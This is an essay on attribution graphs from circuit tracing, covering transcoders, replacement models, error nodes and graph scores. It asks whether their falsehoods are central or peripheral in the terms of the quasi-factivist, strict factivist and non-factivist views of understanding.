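# Central and peripheral falsehoods in attribution-graph explanations

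## What an attribution graph shows and where it departs from the model

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model arrived at one output. Its nodes stand for the words of the prompt, intermediate items that people can usually name ("Texas", say, or "about to name a city"), and possible next words. Each arrow carries a number that measures how much one item contributed to the next. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) set out the method in its current form at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and other groups have since rebuilt the method for open models. Some papers use the term "feature circuit" instead, which *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes as a directed graph that explains how each feature and each output arose.

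Researchers draw attribution graphs from a simplified copy of the model. The copy is inexact in ways its makers have measured, so it is reasonable to ask whether a graph drawn from it still explains the model's answer.

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, who replicated the method across five organizations in 2025, traced how Gemma-2 2B, a small open model, handles the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Items for Texas became active first and led to items that promote the word "Austin". Shortcut paths also ran straight from Dallas to Austin. The natural reading is that the model got to Austin by way of Texas, with some help from a direct association between the two cities. Suppose, though, that much of the input to the Texas items comes from a place where the copy failed, so that nobody can tell what it was. The graph would look the same whether that input only indicated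 that the sentence is about places or was what picked out Texas rather than Oklahoma.

Some philosophers of understanding, the quasi-factivists, hold that an explanation can still provide understanding if its falsehoods are peripheral and its central claims are true. Ameisen and colleagues discuss the defects of their method at length but do not describe them as central or peripheral, so any such judgment is an inference from their findings. Making it requires some detail about how a graph is built, because each defect enters at a specific step.

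### The model and its sparse copy

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector in two stages. Attention moves information between tokens, for example from "Dallas" to the last word of the prompt. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's vector separately. After the final layer, the model uses the last token's vector to compute a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

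The MLPs are the hard part of the model to interpret because a single neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things. This is probably because the model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a transcoder, to produce the same outputs as the MLPs from the same inputs, but with far more units, very few of which are active at any moment. These units are the features of an attribution graph. To label a feature, a researcher looks at the passages of text that activate it most strongly and at the tokens it promotes.

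Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Write xⱼ for the residual stream at layer j, at one token, and yⱼ for the output of the MLP there. The CLT first computes how active its features at that layer are:

aⱼ = JumpReLU(Eⱼ xⱼ)

Eⱼ, the encoder, is a matrix with one row per feature. Each row is a direction, and the product measures how far the residual stream points along it. JumpReLU sets every result below a threshold to zero and leaves the others alone. The CLT then rebuilds the MLP output by adding up the contributions of active features at this layer and at all earlier ones:

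ŷⱼ = D₁ⱼ a₁ + D₂ⱼ a₂ + … + Dⱼⱼ aⱼ

The decoder matrix Dᵢⱼ holds the vectors that features of layer i add at layer j. ŷⱼ is a reconstruction of the true output yⱼ and may differ from it.

Training reduces two quantities at once. The first is the squared distance between ŷⱼ and yⱼ, summed over the layers. The second is a penalty on active features, which behaves roughly like a count of them because it uses a hyperbolic tangent, which levels off for strong activations. Allowing more active features would make the reconstruction closer but harder to read. Larger transcoders do reduce the error, but at any given size some of it results from keeping the number of active features small enough to examine.

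A per-layer transcoder has a decoder only for its own layer. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) takes more compute to train, and its main benefit is shorter graphs. For an analogy prompt that asks for the country of Copenhagen, the graph that Ameisen and colleagues built with per-layer transcoders had a seven-step path of Copenhagen features in successive layers. In the CLT graph, these collapsed into features at the first layer. The shorter graph is much easier to read, but the model itself may take several steps to do what the CLT does in one. Per-layer transcoders also remain in use. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used them in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* to build graphs for open Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters.

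The replacement model is the original model with its MLPs replaced by the features of a trained transcoder. Attention still runs as usual. An error in an early layer alters the residual stream, so the next layer's features receive inputs unlike any in their training, and the same happens in later layers. Matching the original model's output is therefore difficult. In March 2025, the replacement model built with the largest CLT for Anthropic's 18-layer research model agreed with the original on the most likely next token for 50% of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had included only prompts that the original model completes correctly with less than 80% confidence, in order to exclude easily guessed tokens. Agreement would presumably have been higher with those tokens included.

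### A copy corrected for one prompt

A copy that gives a different answer half the time is a poor basis for explaining the model's answer, so researchers build a corrected version, the local replacement model, for each prompt they want to study. They first run the original model on the prompt and record its computation. At every layer and token, they compute what the transcoder missed, the difference yⱼ − ŷⱼ, and add it back as a constant. They also hold fixed the recorded attention patterns (how much each token drew on each earlier one) and the denominators the model used to rescale its vectors. Everything the corrected copy computes on that prompt then matches the original exactly, including the scores for the next token.

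This match is guaranteed by construction, so it is no evidence that the model reached its output by the steps in the graph. The error term is whatever the reconstruction missed, so adding the two gives the true output however poor the reconstruction is. Even a transcoder with no active features would match, since the error term would then be the entire MLP output. The match is still useful because it ensures that the graph is about the output the model actually produced.

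Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected copy to a tangent that approximates a curve at a point. The two agree at that point and close to it, but diverge further out. Hanna and Ameisen note that the copy behaves identically to the original only on the given input, because the error terms are specific to that input. Suppressing the Texas features in the original model, for instance, can change everything downstream, including whatever the transcoder failed to capture. In the corrected copy, the error terms stay constant. Ameisen and colleagues use "mechanistic faithfulness" for how similarly the two respond to such changes, and measuring it requires experiments on the original model.

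The distinction also applies to other methods. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of how networks store features and how researchers try to recover them, grade claims about features on a six-level scale. They separate the claim that a recovered component can substitute for part of a network from the stronger claim that the component causally explains the network's computation. On their account, claims near the top of the scale require intervening on the feature and measuring what changes. An exact match on one prompt doesn't show even that the components can substitute for part of the network unaided, because the match depends on adding the errors back.

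### Nodes, edges and influence

The attribution graph describes the corrected copy. It has four kinds of node:

- token nodes, one for each token of the prompt, which have no inputs;
- feature nodes, one for each active feature at each token;
- error nodes, one for each layer and token, which hold what the transcoder missed there and also have no inputs;
- output nodes, for the likeliest next tokens.

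An edge runs from a source s to a target t, and for a source feature its weight is a product:

edge(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

The first factor is how active the source is on this prompt. The second is a fixed linear weight, which measures how far the source's decoder vectors, the vectors it adds to the residual stream, point in the direction the target responds to after they pass through the frozen attention and the residual connections. For an error node, the recorded error vector replaces the decoder vectors, and for a token node, the token's embedding does.

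Attention and normalization are frozen so that, with features standing in for the MLPs, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's own threshold. A feature's input before the threshold is then exactly the sum of its incoming edges. If the edges into a Texas feature add up to 10, and 6 of that comes from "Dallas", then "Dallas" supplied six tenths of the input. Hanna and Ameisen describe these direct effects as exact given the model's attention patterns and normalization denominators. If a node affects a feature by changing where attention goes, no edge includes that effect.

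Few contributions are direct, so researchers also need a measure of how much a node matters to the output along all the paths that lead there. Ameisen and colleagues proceed as follows. They take the absolute value of every edge weight, and then rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. The resulting matrix A gives, for every target, the share of its input that comes from each source. The square A² then gives influence along paths of two steps, since each entry multiplies the shares along a path and adds up over paths. The total is

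B = A + A² + A³ + …

which can be computed in one go as (I − A)⁻¹ − I, with I the identity matrix. The series comes to an end, because no path in the graph ever loops back. A node's influence on the output is its entry in the row of B that belongs to the output token, or an average over several output tokens weighted by their probabilities.

In a toy example with invented numbers, a graph has one token node, "Dallas", one Texas feature, one error node and the output "Austin". The Texas feature receives an edge of weight 3 from "Dallas" and one of weight 1 from the error node, so their shares of its incoming weight are 0.75 and 0.25. "Austin" receives an edge of weight 4 from the Texas feature and a direct edge of weight 1 from "Dallas", so their shares are 0.8 and 0.2. The influence of "Dallas" on "Austin" is 0.2 through the direct edge plus 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 through the Texas feature, for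 a total of 0.8. The error node acts only through the Texas feature, so its influence is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2.

These two numbers give the replacement score, which is the share of the influence on the output that starts at input tokens rather than at error nodes, here 0.8 out of 1. The score is also the chance that a random walk backward from the output ends at a token, if the walk picks each incoming edge with a probability equal to that edge's share. The walk can only end at a token or at an error node.

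The completeness score is more lenient than the replacement score. It is the average share of each node's immediate input that comes from something other than an error node, with more weight given to nodes with more influence. In the toy case, "Austin" has all its inputs accounted for and Texas has three quarters, so the weighted average is about 0.89. The gap between the two scores grows as paths get longer. If every step of a three-step chain draws a tenth of its input from an error node, completeness is 0.9, but the share that can be traced back to the prompt is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. The gap is wider in a real case, the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". Ameisen and colleagues report completeness scores of 0.80 with a CLT and 0.78 with per-layer transcoders, compared with replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37.

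Both scores use absolute values, so neither distinguishes a contribution that promotes the answer from one that works against it. Nor does either score show where in the graph the unknown influence enters. In a variant of the toy case, the Texas feature gets all its input from "Dallas", and the error node feeds "Austin" directly. The shares into "Austin" are 0.6 from Texas, 0.2 from "Dallas" and 0.2 from the error node. The replacement score is again 0.8, and completeness moves only from 0.89 to 0.88. Yet a quarter of the input to the Texas feature is unknown in the first graph, while in the second the route through Texas is fully traced and the unknown input goes straight to "Austin". This difference matters considerably when judging whether the explanation "by way of Texas" holds, but it hardly affects the scores.

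### How closely the copies fit

The original figures are from March 2025. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model of the time, had 30 million features, of which 235 were active on an average token, and an error of 21.7%. Both errors are averages over layers, measured on reconstructions that start from the original model's own activations. The 11.5% error is consistent with the 50% agreement on next tokens for the 18-layer model, because when the copy runs on its own, an error of about a tenth at each layer can accumulate over the 17 layers after the first.

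Results for open models are similar. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) present *CLT-Forge*, a software library for training CLTs, and report variance explained of about 0.7 to 0.8, a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. One of their graphs, for the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is' on GPT-2, has a replacement score of 0.77. These scores are not evidence of progress over the 0.61 above, because the models and prompts differ and 0.61 is the score of a single graph. Evaluation choices also affect the scores. For their own GPT-2 scores, Lindsey and colleagues put an extra token in front of every prompt and left it out of the attribution, because GPT-2's unusually large first-token vectors would otherwise distort the result.

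Both models in *CLT-Forge* are small, but transcoders also exist for larger ones. The main open tool is *circuit-tracer*, whose 2026 page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, listed transcoder sets for the Gemma-3 family up to 27 billion parameters and for GPT-OSS 20B. This list does not measure how well the transcoders fit, and a figure for a model with one billion parameters cannot establish the fit for larger models.

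Within a given design, reconstruction error and replacement score track each other closely, but a better fit by one measure does not always mean a better fit by another. Lindsey and colleagues took a set of per-layer transcoders for GPT-2 and trained it further to make the replacement model's predictions resemble the original's. The divergence between the two sets of predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, while the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. A drop that small matters little, but the closer match in outputs clearly did not increase the share of the computation that one could trace. Draye and colleagues instead trained on the replacement score directly and found the results unstable and noisy.

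A score of 0.8 means that a fifth of the influence on the output, by this measure, starts from something nobody can interpret. This is a useful warning about the graph as a whole. It would determine whether an explanation is sound only if every part of the graph mattered equally to the question, and in the Texas case they clearly do not.

### Where a graph departs from the model

Error nodes are the most visible departure from the model. Each one shows how far the features fall short at a particular layer and token, but not what they miss. Because an error node has no inputs, any path traced back to it stops there, and the graph does not show what the model did earlier to produce that contribution. Lindsey and colleagues say that in many cases there are too many error nodes to trace the important part of a circuit.

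An attribution graph shows that information about Dallas reached the last token, since its edges include what the frozen attention carried across, but it doesn't show why the model attended to "Dallas". No node represents the missing reason, and its absence doesn't lower the replacement score, so a graph could score close to 1 and still omit the only interesting part of the computation.

Researchers also remove or merge parts of a graph to make it legible. Around a hundred features are active at each token, so even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning removes the nodes and edges with little calculated influence; at the usual settings, the remaining nodes account for about 80% of the total. When Lindsey and colleagues score a pruned graph, they add the contribution of each removed feature to the error node at the same place, so the score reflects this loss. Analysts then group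 features with similar roles into supernodes by hand and give each group a single label. By default, the graph leaves out inactive features, even where the model could give its answer only because they were inactive. Unlike the other omissions, these are researchers' choices, and researchers can mostly reverse them by going back to the full graph or adding the inactive features they suspect are relevant.

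The last departure differs from the others in that the graph may contain something false rather than leave something out. The features and the connections between them belong to the transcoder, which is trained to reproduce the model's MLP outputs with few active features. This training doesn't guarantee that the transcoder computes those outputs the way the model does. A CLT feature that writes to ten layers may stand in for a chain of ten small steps in the model, or for a loop in which two ideas reinforce each other. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a CLT with no reconstruction error on its training data might have learned a fundamentally different function, which would diverge from the model's on unfamiliar inputs. Its graphs for ordinary prompts would have empty error nodes and perfect scores, but could still show the wrong steps.

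## The view that an explanation's central claims must be true

A graph that contains a false step might still be worth having. Most explanations people rely on contain some falsehood, and philosophers who study understanding disagree about how much falsehood an explanation can contain, and where, before it stops providing any understanding.

Epistemologists usually separate two kinds of understanding. Someone who understands why a house burned down has understanding-why. Someone who understands organic chemistry has objectual understanding, so called because the object of "understands" is a subject matter instead of a clause. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*, a survey of the field, reports wide agreement that understanding-why requires truth. In an example from Duncan Pritchard, a man believes that an arsonist burned down his house when the cause was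 faulty wiring. His explanation may be coherent, but he doesn't understand why his house burned down. Understanding organic chemistry involves many claims, and it is much less obvious that all of them must be true.

An attribution graph has features of both. It answers a why-question, such as "Why did the model answer 'Austin'?", with a network of claims about how the parts of a computation depend on each other. Stephen Grimm, cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, similarly describes the object of objectual understanding as a system whose elements depend on one another. So it seems fair to treat the model's computation on one prompt as a small subject matter. The why-question is still needed to identify the claims that, if false, would leave a reader in the same position as the man with the arson story.

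### The case for a moderate demand

Knowledge is factive, meaning that nobody can know something false. Kvanvig calls objectual understanding quasi-factive ("Responses to Critics", in Haddock, Millar and Pritchard, eds., *Epistemic Value*, 2009). He holds that understanding a subject means grasping how pieces of information about it fit together, and that the pieces central to the understanding must be true, though the others can be false.

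The best case for this position is that the alternatives on either side of it are unattractive, as Carter and Gordon (2016) argue in *Objectual Understanding, Factivity and Belief*. If understanding a subject required no true beliefs about it, a coherent delusion would count as understanding, and two people who each denied everything the other believed about a subject could understand it equally well. Ordinary disagreements would also stop making sense. If one person says that a friend understands quantum mechanics, and another replies that the friend's books were full of false information, the reply is plainly relevant, which it wouldn't be if truth had nothing to do with understanding. People also retract claims to understand something, as a student does who thought she understood a course until she saw her grade.

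At the other extreme, if understanding a subject required every belief about it to be true, hardly anyone would understand anything. An expert with one false belief about a minor part of her field would not count as understanding it. The rule also fits badly with how people often say that one person understands a subject better than another, even when both have made some mistakes.

Carter and Gordon conclude that something like Kvanvig's moderate demand must be right, though they leave open what makes a belief central. Their argument supports some middle position, but there is more than one. Ross (2021), who defends the strict view in *The Truth About Better Understanding?*, describes quasi-factivists as accepting some falsehood if either it stays at the periphery or a person's true commitments outnumber the false ones. These tests are very different. A graph with two hundred correct edges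 and one wrong one passes the majority test wherever the wrong edge lies, even if it is the edge from Texas to "Austin". The majority test also gives the wrong verdict on the arson story, because the man may be right about the address, the hour and the number of fire engines.

The test of centrality does better here, though Kvanvig admits that it is vague how much falsehood is compatible with understanding and which pieces of information are central. He doesn't regard this as a defect, because he argues that any view must connect understanding to the facts somehow and that the connection will never be precise.

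Wayne Riggs, a critic of Kvanvig, claimed to understand his wife although he was mistaken about how she had come to have a certain aversion. Kvanvig replies that if Riggs means her psychological makeup (her moods, fears and motives), the origin of the aversion is not central. If Riggs means her life story, Kvanvig is inclined to think that the mistake does undermine the claim. So whether a false belief is central or peripheral depends on what the person claims to understand, and nobody can classify the belief without settling that first.

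Kvanvig points out that one can understand phlogiston theory, the old theory that burning releases a special substance, without thereby understanding combustion. Similarly, a researcher could use an attribution graph to understand the replacement model, a simplified copy of the language model, without understanding the language model itself. On his account, understanding the world through an idealized model also requires grasping how the model relates to reality, including how far it departs from it. So to understand the language model through the graph, a reader also needs true beliefs about where the copy is reliable.

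Carter and Gordon make the related point that a student who has mastered Ptolemy's astronomy, and knows that it is false, does understand it. She believes only that, according to Ptolemy, the sun goes round the earth. One could defend any attribution graph in this way. "According to the replacement model, Texas features promoted 'Austin'" is true even if the language model did nothing of the sort. But the claim is then about the replacement model rather than the language model, just as the student understands Ptolemy's theory but has so far learned rather little about the planets.

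Kvanvig also recognizes a looser, honorific use of words like "knowledge" and "understanding". For example, people speak of the current state of scientific knowledge but concede, if pressed, that some of it is false. Similarly, someone who says that researchers now understand how a model adds numbers may mean only that their account is the best available. This use is reasonable, but it doesn't meet Kvanvig's standard for understanding.

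### Idealizations and a comparative version

Many falsehoods in science are deliberate, and Moti Mizrahi has defended quasi-factivism against the objection that science needs them. The standard example is the ideal gas law, whose usual derivation assumes that gas particles do not interact. As Doyle, Egan and colleagues report in *Non-Factive Understanding*, Mizrahi answers that a law need not give the whole truth about gases, and that scientists can specify the conditions in which it holds, roughly low pressure and high temperature. They can then either discard an idealized claim or treat it as approximately true within those limits, and use more accurate equations to explain the deviations.

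An attribution graph has precise but very narrow limits. The corrected copy matches the language model on one prompt, with attention held fixed, and even an exact match there doesn't guarantee that the model used the same mechanisms as the copy. Doyle and colleagues argue against Mizrahi that a claim that barely applies to a subject looks peripheral to it. A finding about one prompt may be peripheral to how a model writes acronyms in general, but it is hardly peripheral to how the model completed that prompt.

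Their larger complaint is that the line between centre and periphery makes quasi-factivism too easy to defend. Without a principled way to draw the line, a quasi-factivist can dismiss any inconvenient falsehood as peripheral, and no example will ever refute the view. They therefore state it without the distinction. In their version, if a claim p provides understanding of some object x, then either

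- p is true, or
- one would understand x better by not accepting p, or by accepting something more accurate in its place.

A false claim doesn't count against quasi-factivism if it can be improved on. Copernicus held, falsely, that the planets move in circles, but his theory improved on Ptolemy's, and Kepler's improved on his. Refuting quasi-factivism requires a falsehood that provides understanding and that no correction would improve on. Doyle and colleagues think the assumption of non-interacting particles is such a falsehood.

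They offer this as a more precise statement of the position they oppose, but it is a different position. An explanation can satisfy either this position or Kvanvig's without satisfying the other.

The two versions differ over a false central claim that it would help to correct. On Kvanvig's version, the claim doesn't provide understanding, except perhaps in the honorific sense. The comparative version allows that Copernicus understood the planets to some degree and that Kepler understood them better. By that standard, a graph with a wrong central step could provide some understanding of the model's answer, as long as a corrected graph would provide more, which it nearly always would.

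Suppose a false claim is so minor that correcting it would improve nobody's understanding. Kvanvig thinks understanding tolerates exactly this kind of falsehood, but on the comparative version it counts against quasi-factivism. Doyle and colleagues allow p to be a whole body of claims that is false because one part of it is. If an explanation of "Austin" gives the weight of a trivial edge as 0.02 instead of 0.03, and the right figure would add nothing to anyone's understanding, then this rounding error is enough to refute quasi-factivism. Presumably they don't want their argument to rest on such a case. They could reply that any gain in accuracy brings some gain in understanding, but they set out to deny that claim.

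Kvanvig's version therefore suits graphs better, since the aim there is to find which errors undermine an explanation. The comparative version does suggest a useful exercise, which is to ask how correcting each falsehood would affect the explanation.

### The acronym graph, claim by claim

No published work seems to apply quasi-factivism to circuit tracing by name, so applying it here is an inference that joins two separate literatures. But interpretability researchers do something similar in practice. When Ameisen and colleagues test whether the language model uses the mechanisms in their case studies, they focus on the mechanisms they consider interesting or important.

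A graph is a diagram and has no beliefs. Ross makes the same point about books, saying that a history of the Peloponnesian War doesn't understand the war, though its reader may. So the claims that can be sorted into central and peripheral are the ones a reader accepts based on the graph.

Ameisen and colleagues introduce their method with an invented organization. They gave the 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the acronym with "DAG", which, capitalization aside, is a single token. Suppose the question is how the model got from the name to those letters. A reader of their simplified graph would come away with roughly these claims:

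1. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promoted features for writing that word's first letter in its proper position.
2. These letter features promoted features for writing "DAG", and also the output "DAG" itself.
3. The word features had direct effects on the output too, which attention carried without any other feature in between.
4. Features for being inside an acronym, and for following an N at the start of one, promoted the output.
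5. Three features that respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts played the same part.
6. "National" had minimal influence on the output.

The claims about word features and letter features are central because together they make up the answer that the model took the first letter of each remaining word and put the letters in order. If the letter features had not promoted "DAG", the model might instead have produced a familiar string that happened to fit, since DAG is a common computing abbreviation for a kind of graph.

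The three "Digital" features are peripheral. Ameisen and colleagues group them because only the word's first letter, D, matters for this prompt. If there were actually four such features, or if one also responded to "digit", the answer would still hold.

The direct effects are harder to classify as central or peripheral. If they had carried most of the influence, the letter features would have mattered little. But for "Analytics", at least, Ameisen and colleagues report that most of the contribution is indirect and runs through the letter features and the groups that follow them, in layer 13 and later. The direct effects of that word therefore look peripheral. The acronym features mainly help explain why the model wrote an acronym at all, which a reader who asks only about the letters can take for granted.

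"National" is hard to classify as central or peripheral. Its traced influence is minimal, and saying so describes the graph correctly. But Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word contributes mainly by affecting where the model attends, which their method does not explain. A reader who concludes that the first word of the name hardly mattered is therefore going beyond the graph and may well be wrong. The prompt already supplies the N, so the model has to skip "National" and start with "Digital", and the word might play some part in this. If it does, it helps explain why the answer was "DAG" and not "NDA", and a claim about it belongs near the centre of the explanation. This is speculation, but nothing in the graph rules it out.

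Other claims do not appear in the graph. The graph doesn't show why the last token drew on "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", what the error nodes contain, or what the pruned features were doing.

### Which departures are falsehoods

Philosophers of science often use "abstraction" to mean leaving something out and "idealization" to mean deliberately distorting it. A physicist who describes a block sliding down a ramp without mentioning its colour has abstracted. If she sets the friction to zero, she has idealized, because she knows there is friction. Only the idealization introduces a falsehood into her description. Error nodes, frozen attention, pruning and plain misstatement all make an attribution graph differ from the language model, but only some of these differences are falsehoods.

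An error node openly marks a gap in the explanation, because it records an effect without identifying the source. A reader who accepts this acquires no false belief, but she may lose her reason to think that the other claims add up to an explanation. If most of the input to the feature for writing an initial D came from an error node, it would still be true that "Digital" promoted the feature, but that fact would no longer explain much.

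Nothing in the graph indicates that attention was frozen. Freezing it is an abstraction when the graph is used to explain what happened on one prompt, because the attention patterns did have the recorded values and the graph omits how they arose. It becomes an idealization when the graph is used to make predictions. The corrected copy behaves as if suppressing the "Digital" features would leave attention unchanged, which may be false of the language model. Experiments don't necessarily reveal the difference. When Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the features for each word of the name, the matching letter features weakened, as predicted from the graph. But they held attention fixed during these experiments too, and they acknowledge that the results don't account for any change the intervention might have caused in it.

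Pruning is also an abstraction, but it can mislead readers because a missing arrow between two boxes in a diagram suggests that one had no effect on the other. The simplified diagrams leave out even more. Ameisen and colleagues say that these often exclude "boring" but necessary parts, such as features that mark an addition prompt as a math problem, so they don't measure how much of the behaviour the diagrams account for. A reader who took such a diagram as complete would have a false belief about what the model needed.

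A wrong label or a wrong step is false from the start. For example, when Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers, they took one feature to represent sums that end in 5, based on the texts in which it was active and what came next in them. The feature actually responded more narrowly, to additions in which one number ends in 6 and the other in 9.

For a reader who wants to know why 36 + 59 came out with a final 5, the mistake is peripheral, since 6 + 9 ends in 5 on either label. For a reader who wants to know how the model adds, it is central, and a short argument from the same paper shows why. A feature that reads the two numbers directly adds up a contribution from each of them and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Write f(a, b) for the total when the numbers end in a and b. Because the contributions simply add,

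f(6, 9) + f(7, 8) = f(6, 8) + f(7, 9)

Suppose the feature is active for both 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. Both terms on the left are then above the threshold, so at least one term on the right must be too. This means the feature is also active for 6 + 8 or 7 + 9, neither of which ends in 5. So no feature can detect sums ending in 5 in general directly from the digits. The computation needs an intermediate step, a kind of lookup table with entries such as "6 and 9", and an explanation with the wrong label leaves that step out.

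Nobody intended the error in the mislabelled feature, so it is neither an abstraction nor an idealization, and it is harder to excuse. Philosophers who defend idealizations are usually defending falsehoods that scientists know to be false. Doyle and colleagues, for example, hold that scientists accept the assumption of non-interacting particles for certain purposes without believing it. The researchers who mislabelled the addition feature, however, believed their label. The steps that a cross-layer transcoder merges into one are a less clear case, because its designers warn that this can happen. Readers who know of the risk can allow for it, but others will take the single step literally.

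An omission becomes a falsehood when somebody claims that the explanation is complete. "Features for these three words promoted 'DAG'" is true whatever else the graph leaves out, but "Nothing else promoted 'DAG'" is false if a single error node also promoted it. Ameisen and colleagues don't claim completeness, and call the circuits they describe only a partial description of the model's computation. Yet an explanation usually implies a weaker kind of completeness, which is that nothing left out would change the answer. A fire inspector who blames the wiring means that nobody needs to look further to understand why the house burned down, even though the fire also needed oxygen.

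This weaker claim is central to any explanation that includes it, because the answer has to change if the claim is false. A quasi-factivist therefore can't excuse an error node, an unexplained attention pattern or a pruned edge just because it is an omission. The omission is tolerable if what it leaves out is peripheral. Researchers can check this for a pruned edge by going back to the full graph, but the graph doesn't contain the information they would need to check it for an error node or an attention pattern.

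## Two rival views of falsehood in understanding

Quasi-factivists tolerate peripheral falsehoods in an explanation but not central ones, and philosophers have attacked this compromise from both sides. Strict factivists hold that understanding consists only of truths, which excludes even minor false claims. Non-factivists hold that a false claim can be part of what someone understands, and sometimes the main part. Both camps developed their views by thinking about scientific models known to be inexact. Nearly all of this work is older than attribution graphs, so applying it to circuit tracing is again an inference.

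### Falsehoods as tools

Scientists often use deliberate falsehoods, such as infinite populations and frictionless surfaces, and a strict factivist has to explain how these help anyone understand anything. Lawler (2019), in *Scientific understanding and felicitous legitimate falsehoods*, answers that a falsehood can help a person reach an understanding without being part of its content. For example, a sailor can work out the ship's position by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the earth. There is no such sphere, but the sailor ends up knowing the ship's correct position. Lawler calls this the extraction view, because the content of understanding includes only the truths that people extract from a false model. The falsehoods are therefore in neither the core of that content nor its periphery. Le Bihan (2019), in *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods*, similarly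 argues that the falsehoods in inaccurate models have instrumental value, and offers this as the best reading of Catherine Elgin, the most prominent non-factivist.

The sailor knows that the sphere is a fiction and can set it aside. In an example of Elgin's, by contrast, an eight-year-old believes the falsehood that humans descended from apes. Strictly speaking, humans and the other great apes descended from a common ancestor that was not an ape. Yet the child is clearly better off than one who thinks that humans came from butterflies, and Elgin concludes that a false belief can be central to a real but limited understanding. Ross replies that people can recover true beliefs from false or partly inaccurate ones, whether or not they notice the inaccuracy. The child presumably also comes to believe that humans had non-human ancestors and that these looked more like apes than like butterflies,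 both of which are true.

Readers of attribution graphs are usually in the child's position, since they can't tell in advance which step of a graph is wrong. If Ross is right, a reader who believes a wrong step can still gain some understanding, consisting of whatever true beliefs come with the false one.

Rice (2021), in *Understanding Realism*, proposes that the truths people get from distorted models are mostly modal, which means that they concern what would happen if things were different. His main example is the Hardy-Weinberg model in population genetics. Suppose that a gene comes in two versions, A1 and A2, with frequencies p and q. In an infinite population that mates at random, without selection, mutation or migration, the possible pairs have these frequencies after one generation:

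A1A1: p², A1A2: 2pq, A2A2: q²

If p is 0.6 and q is 0.4, the frequencies are 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16. A1 then makes up all the genes in the first group and half of those in the second, or 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.6 of the total. It started at 0.6, so later generations have the same frequencies. No real population meets the model's conditions, and biologists know that the factors they have left out matter. But early Darwinians had worried that inheritance would blend parents' traits and gradually destroy the variation that natural selection needs, and the model shows how variation can persist. Rice counts this as correct information about real populations, because biologists can learn from it what would happen to them without the omitted factors.

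Rice also discusses models that contradict one another. Physicists have more than thirty models of the atomic nucleus, some of which treat its particles as moving almost independently and others as strongly coupled. These models can't all be right about the nucleus, but each may show correctly how some of its behaviour depends on some of its properties. The two graphs for the Copenhagen prompt conflict in a similar way on a smaller scale, since the one built with per-layer transcoders has a chain of steps that the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graph lacks. Both graphs may still be right that suppressing the Copenhagen features would change the answer. On Rice's view, a reader can accept that claim without deciding how many steps there are.

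Rice calls understanding factive, but he isn't a strict factivist. He requires most of a person's beliefs about the phenomenon to be true but allows some central ones to be false. He sets no percentage, because beliefs that matter more in a given context carry more weight. Weighting beliefs this way improves on a simple majority test, but it requires some measure of how much each belief matters. Quasi-factivists need nearly the same measure.

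Rice says the most pressing problem for his view is explaining why anyone should trust information from a model they know to be inaccurate. Part of his answer is that physically very different systems, such as fluids and magnets, can behave alike in certain respects, and physicists then group them into the same universality class. If a model and its target share a class, the model's patterns of dependence also hold in the target. Nothing guarantees that a replacement model and the original language model are alike in this way, but researchers can check by experimenting on the original.

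Under strict factivism, the replacement model is therefore only a source of hypotheses. For instance, when Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the word features in the acronym case, they confirmed that the letter features depend on them, at least with attention held fixed. On this view, they understand that dependence in the language model, while any step that nobody has tested is still a hypothesis.

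Lawler holds that what a person understands must be true, and an untested step might well be true. But a lucky guess doesn't seem to be enough for understanding. Gordon (2019), in *Elgin on understanding*, imagines someone who is puzzled by a friend's fear of water and makes up a story in which the friend's parents punished him harshly near water. Evidence later emerges that this is what happened. Gordon concludes that the person didn't understand the fear while the story was only imaginary, even though it was coherent and correct. Rice likewise asks for beliefs that are justified as well as true. An untested path in a graph has more support than a made-up story, but it still doesn't meet Rice's requirement unless the replacement model has proved reliable on similar prompts.

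Doyle and colleagues complain that quasi-factivists can dismiss any awkward falsehood as peripheral. Strict factivists are open to a similar complaint, since they can dismiss the falsehood as a mere tool. To make that convincing, they have to identify truths that explain the phenomenon without the falsehood. Non-factivists think this is impossible in some cases.

### Felicitous falsehoods

Elgin (2007), in *Understanding and The Facts*, argues that a truth requirement on understanding fits neither contemporary science nor the way people ordinarily attribute understanding. She calls falsehoods that aid understanding "felicitous". In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, Elgin (2022) argues that scientists ought to neglect the features their models leave out, because too much information hides the patterns that matter, and many real regularities show up only under idealizing assumptions. She suggests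 in *Models in Scientific Understanding* that idealized models are not just a concession to limited minds, since even an omniscient God would do well to use them to understand the patterns of fluid dynamics.

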